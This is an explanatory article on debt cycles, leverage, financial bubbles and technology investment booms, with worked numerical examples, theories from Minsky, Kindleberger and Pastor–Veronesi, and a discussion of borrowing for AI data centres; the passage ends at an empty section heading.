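# Debt Cycles, Financial Bubbles and Technology Investment Booms

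## Credit cycles and financial bubbles: the basic terms

Debt cycles are recurring swings in how much people and companies borrow and how readily lenders lend. A financial bubble is a rise in the price of an asset, such as a share or a house, beyond what the asset's likely future income justifies, usually followed by a sharp fall. The two often occur together during investment booms in new technologies, which need expensive equipment years before they earn much. Railways in the nineteenth century, electric power in the 1920s and telecommunications in the late 1990s all drew in borrowed money, and in each case many borrowers later failed to repay. Since 2025 the companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed heavily too, and investors disagree about whether this is sound investment or a bubble.

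### Debt, equity and leverage

A company that wants to spend more than it earns can sell shares or borrow. Shareholders supply equity and own whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. The company promises them no fixed sum and no repayment date. Lenders are owed fixed amounts on fixed dates. A company that misses a debt payment is in default, and its lenders can then take assets or push it into bankruptcy. A bad year that would lead a debt-free company to cut or skip its dividend can therefore bankrupt an indebted one.

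Suppose a building costs $100 million and brings in $8 million a year after running costs. Owners who pay the full price with their own money earn 8 per cent. If they instead put up $20 million and borrow $80 million at 6 per cent, they pay $4.8 million in interest and keep $3.2 million, a 16 per cent return on their own money. But if the building's income drops to $4 million, the owners without debt still earn 4 per cent, while those who borrowed are $0.8 million short of their interest bill.

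Leverage is the ratio of assets to equity, here 100 divided by 20, or 5. It multiplies changes in price as well as income:

| Price when the owners sell | Owners who paid all $100m | Owners who borrowed $80m | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110m | gain 10% | gain 50% | gets everything back |
| $90m | lose 10% | lose 50% | gets everything back |
| $70m | lose 30% | lose everything | loses $10m |

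Leverage, the ratio of assets to equity, rises when asset prices fall, even without new borrowing. Suppose the owners of a $100 million building have $80 million of debt and $20 million of equity. If the building's price falls to $90 million, their equity falls to $10 million and their leverage rises from 5 to 9.

The building is the loan's collateral, which the lender may take if the borrower does not pay. The owners' $20 million protects the lender because the collateral still covers the loan unless the building's price falls by more than that. Lenders are usually leveraged themselves, so a loss on one loan can hurt their other customers. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) treats borrowers' debt and lenders' leverage as separate weaknesses. Indebted businesses and households cut their spending when incomes or asset prices fall. Financial firms with too much leverage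 respond to losses by lending less, selling assets or closing.

Few borrowers repay a large loan out of income. After five years the building has left its owners with at most $16 million, and the $80 million is due. They have to refinance, which means repaying the old loan with a new one on whatever terms lenders then offer. If the building would now sell for $90 million and lenders will advance 80 per cent of that, the new loan is $72 million, and the owners must find the other $8 million themselves.

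The interest rate may have changed too. It is the sum of the rate on a safe government bond of the same length and the spread, which is the extra interest lenders charge for taking the risk. If the government rate is still 4 per cent but the spread has gone from 2 points to 5, interest on the smaller loan is about $6.5 million a year, up from $4.8 million on the larger one. The owners may lose the building even though the tenants pay the same rent as before. So a low spread matters most to a borrower when an old loan ends. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news account of the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, put the spreads on US corporate bonds below their long-run median.

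### Measuring the credit cycle

The credit cycle is the repeated expansion and contraction of lending, and of how easy it is to borrow, across an economy. In *The financial cycle and macroeconomics* (2012), Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described a wider "financial cycle" in which beliefs about value, attitudes to risk and the supply of finance reinforce one another. When house prices rise, a house looks like better collateral, so a bank lends more against it and the next buyer can pay more. When prices fall, the process reverses. Borio wrote that for most of the post-war period the idea survived only among economists outside the mainstream, such as Hyman Minsky.

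The simplest measure is the ratio of credit to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. The BIS counts all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, from lenders at home and abroad, but excludes government debt. In many rich countries the ratio has risen for decades, so its level alone is not very informative. Economists therefore look at the credit-to-GDP gap, which Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, define as the ratio minus its long-term trend. A country with credit at 150 per cent of GDP and a trend of 140 per cent has a gap of 10 points. Under Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, a gap above 2 points is a signal for supervisors to consider making banks hold more capital. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis acknowledge that the gap is not based on a formal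 model, but they defend it because it has predicted banking crises two to five years ahead better than any other single indicator they compared.

In *Characterising the financial cycle*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2012) found that credit and house prices moved together in long waves averaging about 16 years, whereas the ordinary business cycle of growth and recession takes one to eight. They used quarterly data from 1960 to 2011 for Australia, Germany, Japan, Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They identified cycles with a statistical filter that keeps only swings of 8 to 30 years, and with an algorithm that marks peaks and troughs directly. Cycles that peaked after 1998 lasted nearly 20 years, compared with 11 for earlier ones, and they link the change to looser financial regulation and to central banks' narrower focus on inflation. Every banking crisis of domestic origin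 in their sample came at or near a peak in the financial cycle.

Schüler (2018), in *Detrending and financial cycle facts across G7 countries*, showed that filters like this one partly create the cycles they appear to detect. The version behind the Basel gap can magnify swings of 20 to 30 years by a factor of up to 204 and remove shorter ones, so very different countries and series appear to have cycles of the same length. Using plain growth rates, which avoid this problem, Schüler still found that credit cycles in the G7 economies averaged about 15 years, compared with 6 for GDP, but the lengths differed across countries and across series, including house and share prices. The evidence therefore supports long credit cycles but not a common length. BIS economists have defended the filter on practical grounds, finding that the gap still outperforms the alternatives, according to Central Banking's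 *BIS paper defends credit gap measure*.

The kind of credit matters for technology booms. Stockhammer, Calvert Jump and colleagues (2018), in *Short and medium term financial-real cycles*, studied seven rich countries from 1970 to 2015 and found cycles of 14 to 26 years in household debt but only 8 to 11 years in business debt. The BIS measure of the 16-year financial cycle is based on credit and house prices, and Drehmann and colleagues found that share prices fit it badly. A boom in railways or data centres depends on business debt and share prices, so it can happen without affecting the BIS measure much.

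In the United States, for example, the Federal Reserve's November 2025 *Financial Stability Report* (2025) put the debt of businesses and households at its lowest in two decades relative to GDP. According to 樊, the ratios for both groups were still falling a year later. Yet borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in the whole of 2023. The $680 billion is roughly 2 per cent of annual US output, small enough for slower borrowing elsewhere to hide it in the overall ratios.

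### Dalio's short and long debt cycles

Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, has explained debt cycles to a wide audience in books and a popular animated video. *How Countries Go Broke* (Dalio, 2025) describes a short cycle of about six years, give or take three. When economic activity is weak, credit is cheap, so people borrow and spend, and prices rise. The central bank then raises interest rates, borrowing falls, and the cycle starts again. Because people like what credit buys, each cycle tends to end with more debt than the last. This buildup of debt forms a long cycle of about 80 years, give or take 25.

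Dalio distinguishes the two by whether the central bank can end them. It can end a short contraction by making borrowing cheaper, but not a long one, because debts have outgrown incomes and the people who hold the debt no longer want to hold it. Dalio's book is mostly about governments, which in his summary get into trouble when holders of their maturing debt will not renew it, the same problem the building owners had. A technology boom comes earlier in the cycle, when private firms borrow too much to invest in inventions that may be transformative.

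Dalio's mechanism is plausible, and much of it agrees with Borio's, but his estimates of the cycles' length are weaker. "Six years, give or take three" covers anything from three years to nine, and the long cycle could last 55 years or 105. Moore (2016), summarising Dalio's video, gives 5 to 8 years for the short cycle and 75 to 100 for the long one. At 80 years each, only about four long cycles fit into the time since 1700 in any one country, which is too few to show a regular period. Reviewing Dalio's *How Countries Go Broke* on FT中文网, the *Financial Times*'s Chinese site, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff called the book "thin on concrete case studies or statistical tests". Rogoff, whose own work with Carmen Reinhart covers eight centuries of debt crises, shares Dalio's worry about US government debt. He disagrees about timing, noting that research finds such crises hard to date with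 any precision until they are close.

Dalio's test for a long cycle is whether cheap money no longer revives the economy, but nobody can apply it until the central bank has tried. The record suggests that credit booms and busts recur at intervals that depend on the country, the kind of borrower and the rules in force. Borio likewise says that the length of the financial cycle is not fixed.

### Why a bubble is hard to see from inside

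A share or a building is worth the income it will bring, with later income counting for less. If the income grows at a steady rate, the value is next year's income divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate. For investors who require 8 per cent, a business that will earn its owners $1 million next year is worth $20 million if earnings grow by 3 per cent a year, about $33 million at 5 per cent, and $50 million at 6 per cent. A buyer who pays $50 million and a sceptic who thinks $20 million is right may therefore agree on every fact about the business today and differ only by three percentage points in the growth they expect.

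This disagreement is wider for new technologies, which have little track record to base forecasts on. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) judged that share prices rested on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms. It added that circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, makes underlying demand hard to gauge. These observations do not prove that there is a bubble.

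Dalio looks for signs of a bubble such as debt that grows much faster than income for about three years, prices that are high relative to any sensible estimate of future cash flows, and heavy buying on credit. Another sign is wealth that exists only on paper. For example, a start-up that has raised $50 million in total can be valued at $1 billion because a few investors paid a high price for a small stake. These signs are useful warnings, but a technology that transforms the economy will also produce several of them.

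Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Shiller, doubts that anyone can reliably do better. Cochrane (2013) explains the reasoning in *Eugene Fama*. When there is a sign that an asset will be worth more, competing traders buy it until the price reflects the news, so the remaining price changes should not be predictable. The same holds for bad news. In WABE's public-radio report *What's A Bubble?*, Fama argued that investors would stop buying if prices were clearly too high, and that people famous for calling a crash may just be the lucky ones among many forecasters. Shiller is known for predicting both the dot-com and the housing crashes, but Fama would be convinced only if he got the next ten right. Shiller replied that he probably could, if he lived long enough.

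Both men have a point. Fama is right that a few correct predictions, picked out afterwards, are poor evidence of skill. *Asset Bubbles*, a teaching handout from Fight Finance, quotes his 2010 remark that most bubbles are "twenty-twenty hindsight". But failure to predict a crash does not show that the price before it was right. A price can be too high for years, and an investor who bets against it early can run out of money before it falls. Saying that AI shares are overpriced is a different claim from saying that they will fall next year, and the second claim needs much more evidence.

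### Who loses if the price is wrong

The debate over bubbles is about whether an asset is overpriced, but who bears the loss if it is depends largely on debt. If the building in the earlier example was overpriced at $100 million and its price falls to $70 million, owners who paid entirely with their own money lose $30 million, and the damage largely stops there. If they borrowed $80 million, they lose their $20 million and the lender loses the other $10 million. If the lender is a bank that funded the loan with $8 million of its own capital and the rest from deposits, the loss exceeds that capital, so the bank fails and its other borrowers must look for credit elsewhere.

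Shareholders who bought with their own money bear their own losses, so even a badly overpriced share need not hurt a bank. Debt can also cause trouble when the asset was not overpriced. The owners who could not refinance had a building that earned exactly what they expected, but their loan came due at a bad time.

Future AI revenue is a guess and will be for years, but the terms of the debt are already set in contracts that name the borrower, collateral, repayment date and any guarantors. Outsiders cannot see all of these terms. 樊 reports more than $1.1 trillion of public debt outstanding for advanced computing in October 2026, plus sizeable private loans that make the total harder to measure.

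## Why technology booms come to run on borrowed money

Lenders rarely fund the first years of a new technology, because an inventor with no sales has no collateral and no income to cover the interest. The early money comes from founders, from venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in young companies) and, at established firms, from the profits on older products. *Levered Ideas*, by Liao and Schmid, models an economy in which companies cannot borrow against an idea until someone has turned it into a working asset. Shareholders value the idea as soon as it appears, while lenders wait for something they could take if the borrower failed. The data are consistent with this. When patent applications were high relative to the stock of capital, companies later carried more debt and paid lower spreads. Liao and Schmid also see the pattern in the venture capital boom of the late 1990s and the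 wave of debt-financed company buyouts in the mid-2000s. The buyouts fit less well, since many of the companies bought were retailers, utilities or hospital chains.

### How a boom outgrows its own money

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger wrote in *Anatomy of a Typical Crisis* that a boom usually starts with a "displacement", an outside shock big enough to raise expected profits in at least one important part of the economy. The shock can be a war, a harvest or a change in financial rules, but it is often an invention. In the United States, it was the car, electrification and the telephone in the 1920s, and cheap computing and communication in the 1990s.

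Companies in a technology boom can at first pay for new plants from their own earnings, but the better the technology sells, the sooner they turn to lenders. A firm whose older business brings in $20 million a year can build one $20 million plant each year from that income. If the first plant sells out and customers want five more at once, the firm needs $100 million. It can spend five years building them and let a rival serve those customers, or it can raise the money from outside. Borrowing lets the present owners keep everything the plants earn above the interest, instead of sharing the profits with new shareholders, and in most countries interest also reduces the tax bill.

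Lenders, meanwhile, become more willing to lend. Few borrowers default while business is good, so banks come to think lending is safer and accept smaller down payments. Kindleberger also stressed competition, as new lenders ease their terms to win customers and established ones follow to keep their market share. Rising prices hide this loosening. If the $100 million building in the earlier example rises in value to $130 million, its owners can raise their debt from $80 million to $100 million and spend the money elsewhere, and their leverage still falls from 5 to about 4.3. Limits on bank lending do not necessarily stop the process, because banks can lend through subsidiaries and other lenders can step in, just as suppliers lent to their own customers before there were banks.

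The next stage is what Kindleberger called euphoria, in which people buy assets mainly to resell them, partly because they have watched their friends get rich. In the late 1990s Wall Street analysts forecast that US corporate profits would grow by 15 per cent a year for five years, which would have raised profits as a share of the economy to 40 per cent above the previous record. Shares on Nasdaq, the technology-heavy US exchange, rose in value by 41 per cent in 1998 and then at an annual rate of 101 per cent over the following 15 months. When buyers become less eager than sellers, a period of "distress" follows, in which investors try to hold more cash and weaker borrowers miss payments. If the selling becomes a rush, the last stage is "revulsion", when banks stop lending against the assets.

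Alvin Hansen, a leading American follower of Keynes, objected that this pattern suited the merchant economy before the mid-nineteenth century, and that investment by large industrial firms drove later cycles. Kindleberger replied that savings and investment can matter without making credit irrelevant. A more serious weakness is that the pattern comes from studying crises, so it describes well how booms that ended badly unfolded but cannot show what share of credit-fed booms ended without a crisis.

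### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Whether a boom's debts are safe depends on the income available to pay them. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by that test, and Kindleberger used the same groups. For example, if a project's owners borrow $60 million at 6 per cent interest and repay the principal in equal parts over ten years, they owe $3.6 million of interest and $6 million of principal in the first year, or $9.6 million in total.

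| Cash the project earns in the year | Minsky's name | At 6%, with 9.6 due | At 9%, with 11.4 due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | hedge finance | pays everything, 2.4 left over | pays everything, 0.6 left over |
| 5 | speculative finance | pays the interest, 4.6 short on the principal | 0.4 short on the interest alone |
| 3 | Ponzi finance | 0.6 short on the interest | 2.4 short on the interest |

A hedge borrower can pay both interest and principal from income. The term is unrelated to hedge funds. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to refinance part of the principal every year. A Ponzi borrower has to borrow more or sell assets even to pay the interest. The name comes from a Boston swindler of the 1920s who promised depositors 30 per cent a month and paid earlier depositors with money from new ones.

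A rise in interest rates from 6 to 9 per cent moves the project with cash of $5 million a year from speculative to Ponzi finance, even though its earnings have not changed. If the loan has a floating rate, the rise applies to the whole debt at once. If the owners use all their cash to pay lenders and refinance the rest, their debt falls from $60 million to about $42 million in ten years at 6 per cent, but grows to $66 million at 9 per cent.

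Minsky held that an economy made up mostly of hedge borrowers tends to recover its balance after a shock, while one with many speculative and Ponzi borrowers makes the shock worse. Long prosperity moves an economy from the first condition to the second. A lender who has insisted on cash of 12 sees borrowers with 8 repay without trouble, year after year, and a competitor is already lending to borrowers with 5. In *Keynes, Minsky, and Me*, the investor and economist Janeway (2026) traces the idea to Keynes, who thought that people in a boom underestimate the risks of both borrowing and lending. In Janeway's example from 2006, two years before Lehman Brothers failed, banks were funding company buyouts with loans that let the borrower pay interest in new debt instead of cash.

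In Minsky's simplest model, total business profits equal total investment, because one firm's spending on equipment is another firm's revenue. During a boom, this year's investment therefore generates the profits that firms use to service the debts on last year's investment, and borrowers look sound for as long as the investment continues. Minsky added that government deficits also support profits, which is one reason slumps since the 1930s have been milder.

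Ponzi finance can be honest and can fund a good project. A half-built railway earns nothing, so its owners have to borrow to pay the interest until it opens, and it may then earn 12 a year for decades. Until then, lenders cannot easily tell it from a railway that will earn 3. Kindleberger noted that in the 1970s bank loans to Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and other developing countries grew by 30 per cent a year while interest averaged about 8 per cent. New loans more than covered the interest on old ones, so the borrowers always paid on time. When the banks stopped lending, most of these countries in effect defaulted, and lenders lost about $250 billion.

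### Why rivals build too much

A fibre-optic line or a power station takes years to plan and build, so a company has to choose its size before it knows how much customers will want. Suppose they will want 100 units, and four rivals each expect to win 40 per cent of the market and build for it. Together they build capacity for 160 units. This can happen even if all four forecast total demand correctly, because their expected shares add up to 160 per cent. The plants then run at 62.5 per cent of capacity, and if cash falls in proportion, they earn 7.5 instead of the 12 they would have earned at full use. With the debt in the table, that turns each hedge borrower into a speculative one, even before any company cuts prices to fill its empty capacity.

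Each company may see the danger and still build. Dearden et al. (1999) found that even simple models of competition in industries with expensive plant produce cycles of over-capacity, because firms try to build ahead of one another and fail to coordinate. They found signs of both in real industries. A company that holds back may lose its customers for good. According to research reviewed by Sterman and Henderson et al., racing to grow can be rational if size brings lower costs or more customers, if the company can keep those gains, and if its rivals give way. The last condition is the least likely to hold in a boom, because every company may be counting on its rivals to give way.

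Unknown demand adds a further problem, because a company's success is good evidence that it will keep succeeding, until demand runs out. *Shakeouts and Market Crashes* (Barbarino and Jovanovic, 2007) starts from the observation that most new markets are duds and a few become very large. Imagine 100 new products, 60 of which run out of customers after the first round of building. Of the remaining 40, 12 (30 per cent) run out after the second round, and of the remaining 28, 4 (about 14 per cent) run out after the third. A company that has come through two rounds is right to be more confident. But the industry has also built more plant by then, so if capacity overtakes demand, the crash follows the period of greatest confidence. Barbarino and Jovanovic fitted their model to the telecoms industry from 1971 to 2001.

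Companies also learn from one another's investments and can draw the wrong conclusions. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who each have a little private information about a new technology and can see how much others are investing. If the early information is too optimistic, heavy investment seems to confirm it and attracts more investors, even though the technology is poor. *Wall Street and Silicon Valley* (Angeletos, Lorenzoni and Pavan, 2007) finds a similar effect between companies and the stock market, with investment responding too strongly to errors that many people share and too weakly to real changes in profitability.

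### Booms without irrational investors

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2005) presents a model in which technology shares soar and collapse even though everyone is rational. Economists such as Shiller and Carlota Perez, who writes on technological revolutions, have often attributed these swings to irrational investors.

Uncertainty about growth makes a share worth more. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) gives the example of a share that pays a dividend of $1 when investors require a return of 10 per cent. If the dividend is sure to grow by 5 per cent a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, which still averages 5, the share is worth either about $11 or $100, an average of about $56. The average is higher because the faster growth adds $80 to the share's value, while the slower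 growth takes away only about $9.

In the model, a new technology is equally likely to raise or lower productivity. People try it on a small scale, watch the results, and adopt it throughout the economy only if the expected gain is large enough to cover the cost of switching and the risk of being wrong. While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would barely reduce anyone's wealth, so investors require no extra return for the risk, and good news pushes the shares up. As wide adoption becomes likely, everyone's income begins to depend on the technology, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by owning other assets. They therefore require a higher return, and the shares fall even though the technology is succeeding.

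The size of this reversal depends on γ, which measures how strongly people dislike risk. If the economy does not adopt the technology, uncertainty adds ½A²σ² to the logarithm of the new firms' price relative to book value (the accounting value of their assets), where σ² is the variance of the estimated productivity gain and A depends on the time remaining. At the moment of adoption, the term becomes ½A²(1 − 2γ)σ². Pastor and Veronesi set γ at 4, so the multiplier on ½A²σ² goes from 1 to −7.

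In 50,000 simulated histories of a new technology, about 2 per cent ended in wide adoption. In those cases, the ratio of price to book value rose and then fell by an average of 2.9 points over five years. Nobody in the model expects the fall, because wide adoption is still uncertain at every moment. People who study technological revolutions afterwards look only at the 2 per cent, so they find the rise and fall again and again.

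The American record fits Pastor and Veronesi's model in several ways. The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000 and was back at its 1996 level by October 2002, while its sensitivity to movements in the rest of the market doubled. Railway shares behaved similarly around 1857. These tests are not very strict, though, because Pastor and Veronesi use the behaviour of share prices to date the internet's adoption to 2002. A better check is US productivity growth, which rose from 1 per cent a year in 2002 to 2.5 per cent in 2004, about when the model implies it should have. Even if the model is right, many buyers in 1999 may also have been carried away.

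DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007), in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, explain overinvestment rather than high asset prices. In their model, people care about their wealth relative to their neighbours' because they compete for goods whose supply is hard to increase with money made elsewhere. Rigoglioso (2007), describing the research for Stanford's business school, gives houses and daycare as examples, since both cost more where residents are rich.

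Suppose everyone in a town has $100,000 and puts $20,000 of it into a technology that has a one in eight chance of paying seven times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. On average, each person loses $2,500. But if the technology succeeds, the investors have $220,000 each and bid up house prices, and a resident who kept their $100,000 out of it cannot afford to stay. If it fails, everyone else is poorer and houses are cheap. Investing therefore works like insurance against being the only one left out, which people will buy even though they lose money on average. DeMarzo and colleagues show that such overinvestment can continue until the expected return is negative, and that it increases with the riskiness of the technology. A companion paper by the same economists, *Relative Wealth Concerns and Financial Bubbles*, finds that investors may be afraid to bet against a bubble even when it will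 probably burst.

### Who borrows late in a boom

*Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2013) examines the lenders' side, including who was borrowing as well as how much. For each year from 1962 to 2008, it compares the estimated default risk of the US companies that added the most debt with that of the companies that added the least or paid debt off. It also uses a simpler measure that goes back to 1926, the share of new corporate bonds with "high-yield" ratings, which mark the riskier borrowers.

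On both measures, risky companies' bonds did badly after the quality of borrowers had fallen. A typical deterioration (one standard deviation) was followed by a return on high-yield bonds, relative to safe government bonds, that was 4.5 percentage points lower over the next year. The measure based on default risk accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in returns over one year and 29 per cent over three. It also predicted returns better than the growth of total corporate debt did. When total debt grew by 1 per cent, the debt of the safest fifth of companies grew by about 0.7 per cent and that of the riskiest fifth by 1.3 per cent, and most of the predictive power came from the riskiest fifth.

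Borrower quality tended to fall after years with few defaults, which suggests that lenders expect the recent past to continue. Rapid growth in lending can also make the default rate misleadingly low. If 4 of 100 bonds default in a year, the rate is 4 per cent. If companies then issue another 100 bonds, too new to have got into trouble, the same 4 defaults make a rate of 2 per cent. Greenwood and Hanson cite the investor Seth Klarman, who described investors being misled in this way during the junk-bond boom of the 1980s.

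Weak borrowers do not necessarily cause low returns, since weak companies may simply borrow most when lenders charge too little. The 47 years of data, which begin in 1962, also provide less evidence than they seem to because they contain only a handful of credit booms, with borrower quality at its worst in the late 1960s, the 1980s, 1997–98 and 2005–07.

### The Austrian account

Economists of the Austrian school, above all Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, blamed central banks for credit booms. In their view the interest rate should reflect how much people want to save. If a central bank holds it lower, projects with distant returns look profitable when they are not. A payment of $100 in 20 years is worth about $31 today at an interest rate of 6 per cent and $55 at 3 per cent, while $100 in two years goes only from $89 to $94. Spending $40 now to receive $100 in 20 years makes sense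 at 3 per cent but loses money at 6. Companies start too many such projects, there are not enough savings to finish them all, and when rates rise they have to abandon some. New technologies are likely to be among these projects because they have large costs now and profits far off.

According to the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), the economist David Prychitko noted in 2010 that the Austrian theory has much in common with Minsky's. In both, cheap credit during good years leads to debts and projects that cannot last. But the Austrians think the boom requires a policy mistake, while Minsky thought ordinary lenders and borrowers would produce it under any central bank.

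The evidence partly supports the Austrian view. Greenwood and Hanson found that borrower quality declines when government bond yields are low or have recently fallen, and the boom of 2005–07 came after the US central bank had cut its rate to 1 per cent. But borrower quality was also poor in 1997 and 1998, when that rate was mostly above 5 per cent, and controlling for interest rates did little to weaken the link between borrower quality and later losses. An Austrian could answer that 5 per cent was still too low for the economy of 1997, but this is hard to test because nobody can observe the correct rate.

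### Which explanations predict debt

Pastor and Veronesi's model has no company debt. Its only bond is a riskless one that people trade among themselves, so the fall in share prices leaves no unpaid loans. This is a large omission for the railways, since they report that bonds supplied somewhat less than half of the money in American railways in 1850, and shares the rest. DeMarzo and colleagues explain why there is too much investment, and the theories of rivalry explain why there is too much capacity. But companies could pay for either by selling shares, and then shareholders would bear the whole loss.

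Liao and Schmid predict that borrowing follows a rise in share prices, but in their model lenders charge the right price for the risk. That is hard to reconcile with Greenwood and Hanson's findings. Their forecasts of three-year returns on high-yield bonds were clearly below those on government bonds in 14 of the years since 1962, and the high-yield bonds did worse in 13 of them. Rational investors may accept a smaller reward for risk in good times, but not a negative one on bonds that also lose most in a recession. Minsky's account, in which lenders forget about defaults, fits that record better, and low interest rates make it easier to forget.

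Greenwood and Hanson found, however, that the quality of borrowers did not forecast share returns, so overconfidence among lenders and high share prices are at least partly separate. AI shares could fall, as Pastor and Veronesi's model implies, while the technology succeeds and lenders are repaid. The weakest AI borrowers could also default while the strongest companies' shares hold up.

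## How debt turns falling prices into a slump

Output and employment often fall soon after asset prices do, even though the economy still has the same buildings and machines. Debt is one reason. Owners who borrowed owe as much as before on assets that are worth less, and their responses can push prices down further and stop investment that would have been profitable.

### Forced selling

An investor who holds $100 million of shares and bonds with $80 million of debt is in the same position as the building's owners in the earlier example, and a 10 per cent fall in prices raises leverage from 5 to 9. Unlike a building, though, shares and bonds are easy to sell bit by bit. To get back to leverage of 5 with the remaining $10 million of equity, the investor has to cut assets from $90 million to $50 million by selling $40 million and using the money to repay debt.

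| Fall in prices | Assets | Equity | Leverage | Sales needed to return to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $100m | $20m | 5 | none |
| 5% | $95m | $15m | 6.3 | $20m |
| 10% | $90m | $10m | 9 | $40m |
| 15% | $85m | $5m | 17 | $60m |
| 20% | $80m | nothing | no limit | everything |

An investor that keeps its leverage at 5 sells $4 million of assets for every $1 million its assets fall in value. At leverage of 10, the example used in *Liquidity and financial cycles* (Adrian and Shin, 2008), it sells $9 million. Most sellers hold back when prices are low, but a seller with a leverage target sells more the further prices fall.

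The investor could also do nothing and accept leverage of 9. In US data from 1963 to 2006, Adrian and Shin found that households behaved roughly like this. Their leverage fell when their assets gained value and rose when their assets lost value. Commercial banks' leverage hardly moved, as if they had a fixed target. Securities dealers, including the Wall Street investment banks, raised their leverage when their assets grew and lowered it when their assets shrank, so in a downturn they cut back even more than a fixed target requires. Adrian and Shin attribute this to the firms' risk models and to their wish to keep their credit ratings. A bank could instead reduce its leverage by issuing shares, but Adrian and Shin conclude in *Financial Intermediary Balance Sheet Management* that bank owners are reluctant to raise new equity even in good times.

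How far prices eventually fall depends on how easily the market absorbs the sales. Suppose that for every $100 million these investors hold, each $10 million they sell lowers prices by 1 per cent. If bad news lowers prices by 1 per cent, they sell $4 million. Those sales lower prices by another 0.4 per cent, which leads to $1.6 million more in sales, and so on until prices are down by about 1.7 per cent. If the investors' leverage is 10, they sell $9 million after the same news, then $8.1 million, and prices eventually fall by 10 per cent, which wipes out the investors' equity.

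Economists call sales at such depressed prices fire sales. Prices can fall very low because the people who know an asset best are usually in the same business, have similar debts, and are trying to sell too. That leaves outsiders as buyers, and someone who has never run a fibre network will buy one only at a discount.

Ordinary accounts hide this danger because they value a large holding at the price of the latest small trade. *A proposal for impact adjusted valuation* (2012) shows that a highly leveraged investor in a thinly traded market can report a profit that would disappear as the investor sold. It recommends valuing the holding at what it would sell for, allowing for the sale's effect on the price.

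Accounting rules can make the jump more abrupt. US banks may value bonds they intend to keep until repayment at roughly what they paid, whatever the market price. But *The not-so-hidden risks of ‘hidden-to-maturity’ accounting* (2024) explains that if a bank sells any of these bonds, it has to value all of them at market prices. Suppose a bank has $10 million of equity and values such bonds at $100 million, though they would sell for $85 million. If depositors withdraw money and the bank sells $5 million of the bonds to pay them, it has to report a loss of $15 million, more than its equity.

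### Collateral and the supply of credit

Falling prices also reduce what people can borrow, even if nobody has to sell. Kiyotaki and Moore (1997), in *Credit Cycles*, built the standard model of this. It has two groups of people, farmers and gatherers, who both grow fruit on a fixed amount of land. Farmers get more from the land, so they borrow from the gatherers to buy it. But a farmer's crop needs that particular farmer's skill, and a farmer with too much debt could threaten to stop work unless the lenders accept less. The lenders could then take only the land. They therefore never lend more than the land will be worth when the loan falls due:

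R × b ≤ q × k

Here b is the loan, R is 1 plus the interest rate, k is the amount of land and q is the price of land next year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a farmer can borrow up to $100 against a plot that will sell for $105 next year. If the plot's price today is also $105, the farmer has to put down $5.

If the harvest fails, farmers have less money for these down payments and buy less land. The gatherers buy the rest, but only if the yearly cost of holding land falls, because they get less from each extra plot. With fewer plots to harvest, the farmers are still short of money the next year and the year after. Buyers expect these weak years, so the price of land falls at once. That fall further reduces the farmers' equity, and they have to give up still more land.

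The effect is large. Let Δ be the percentage by which the harvest falls short, and let η measure how much land changes hands when the cost of holding it changes. For small shocks, the price of land falls by Δ/η per cent. If η is 1 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, a harvest 1 per cent below normal lowers the price of land by 1 per cent. Since farmers own only $5 of each $105 plot, they lose 21 per cent of their equity, on top of the lost fruit, and end up with 11 per cent less land. A year later they still have 5.5 per cent less than before the shock. Without the expectation of bad years ahead, they would have given up only 1 per cent of their land, and its price would have fallen by 0.05 per cent. If farmers could borrow as much as they liked, neither the price nor the use of land would change at all. Total output stays low after the harvest recovers because land has gone from people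 who use it well to people who use it less well.

These numbers depend heavily on the farmers' leverage of 21. Few companies borrow 95 per cent of the price of their assets. Kiyotaki and Moore reduced the leverage in a fuller version of the model, where farmers also plant trees that lenders will not accept as collateral. The initial impact was then smaller, but the effects lasted longer. The model is therefore more reliable on the direction of the effect than on its size. Kunieda and Kuwahara (2026), in *Collateral Constraints and Land Price Dynamics*, found that land prices in Tokyo, Osaka and Hyogo moved as the model implies when borrowers are at their credit limit, with each price depending on the previous two. The pattern broke when Japan's land bubble collapsed in the early 1990s. Prices could also depend on their recent past for other reasons, such as buyers expecting a trend to continue,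 so this is modest support for the model.

In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, borrowers reach a hard limit on how much they can borrow. *The Financial Accelerator and the Flight to Quality* (Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, 1994) describes a "financial accelerator" in which credit instead becomes more expensive as borrowers get weaker. A lender knows less about a business than its owners do and has to spend money on checking. The owners may also take reckless risks with mostly other people's money. Both problems get worse as the owners' equity shrinks, so the lender charges a higher spread.

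A company that can borrow at 6 per cent in a good year will build a plant that returns 8 per cent. If losses then wipe out most of its equity, lenders ask for 10 per cent and the company drops the plant. The builders and equipment makers lose the order, their own equity falls, and they too pay more for credit. Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist predicted that lenders would move towards safe borrowers at the start of a recession, and that weaker companies would account for more than their share of the fall in activity. Their supporting evidence came partly from a panel of large and small manufacturers. The average interest rate in the economy can therefore change little while small or heavily indebted companies get no loans.

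### Why indebted companies pass up good projects

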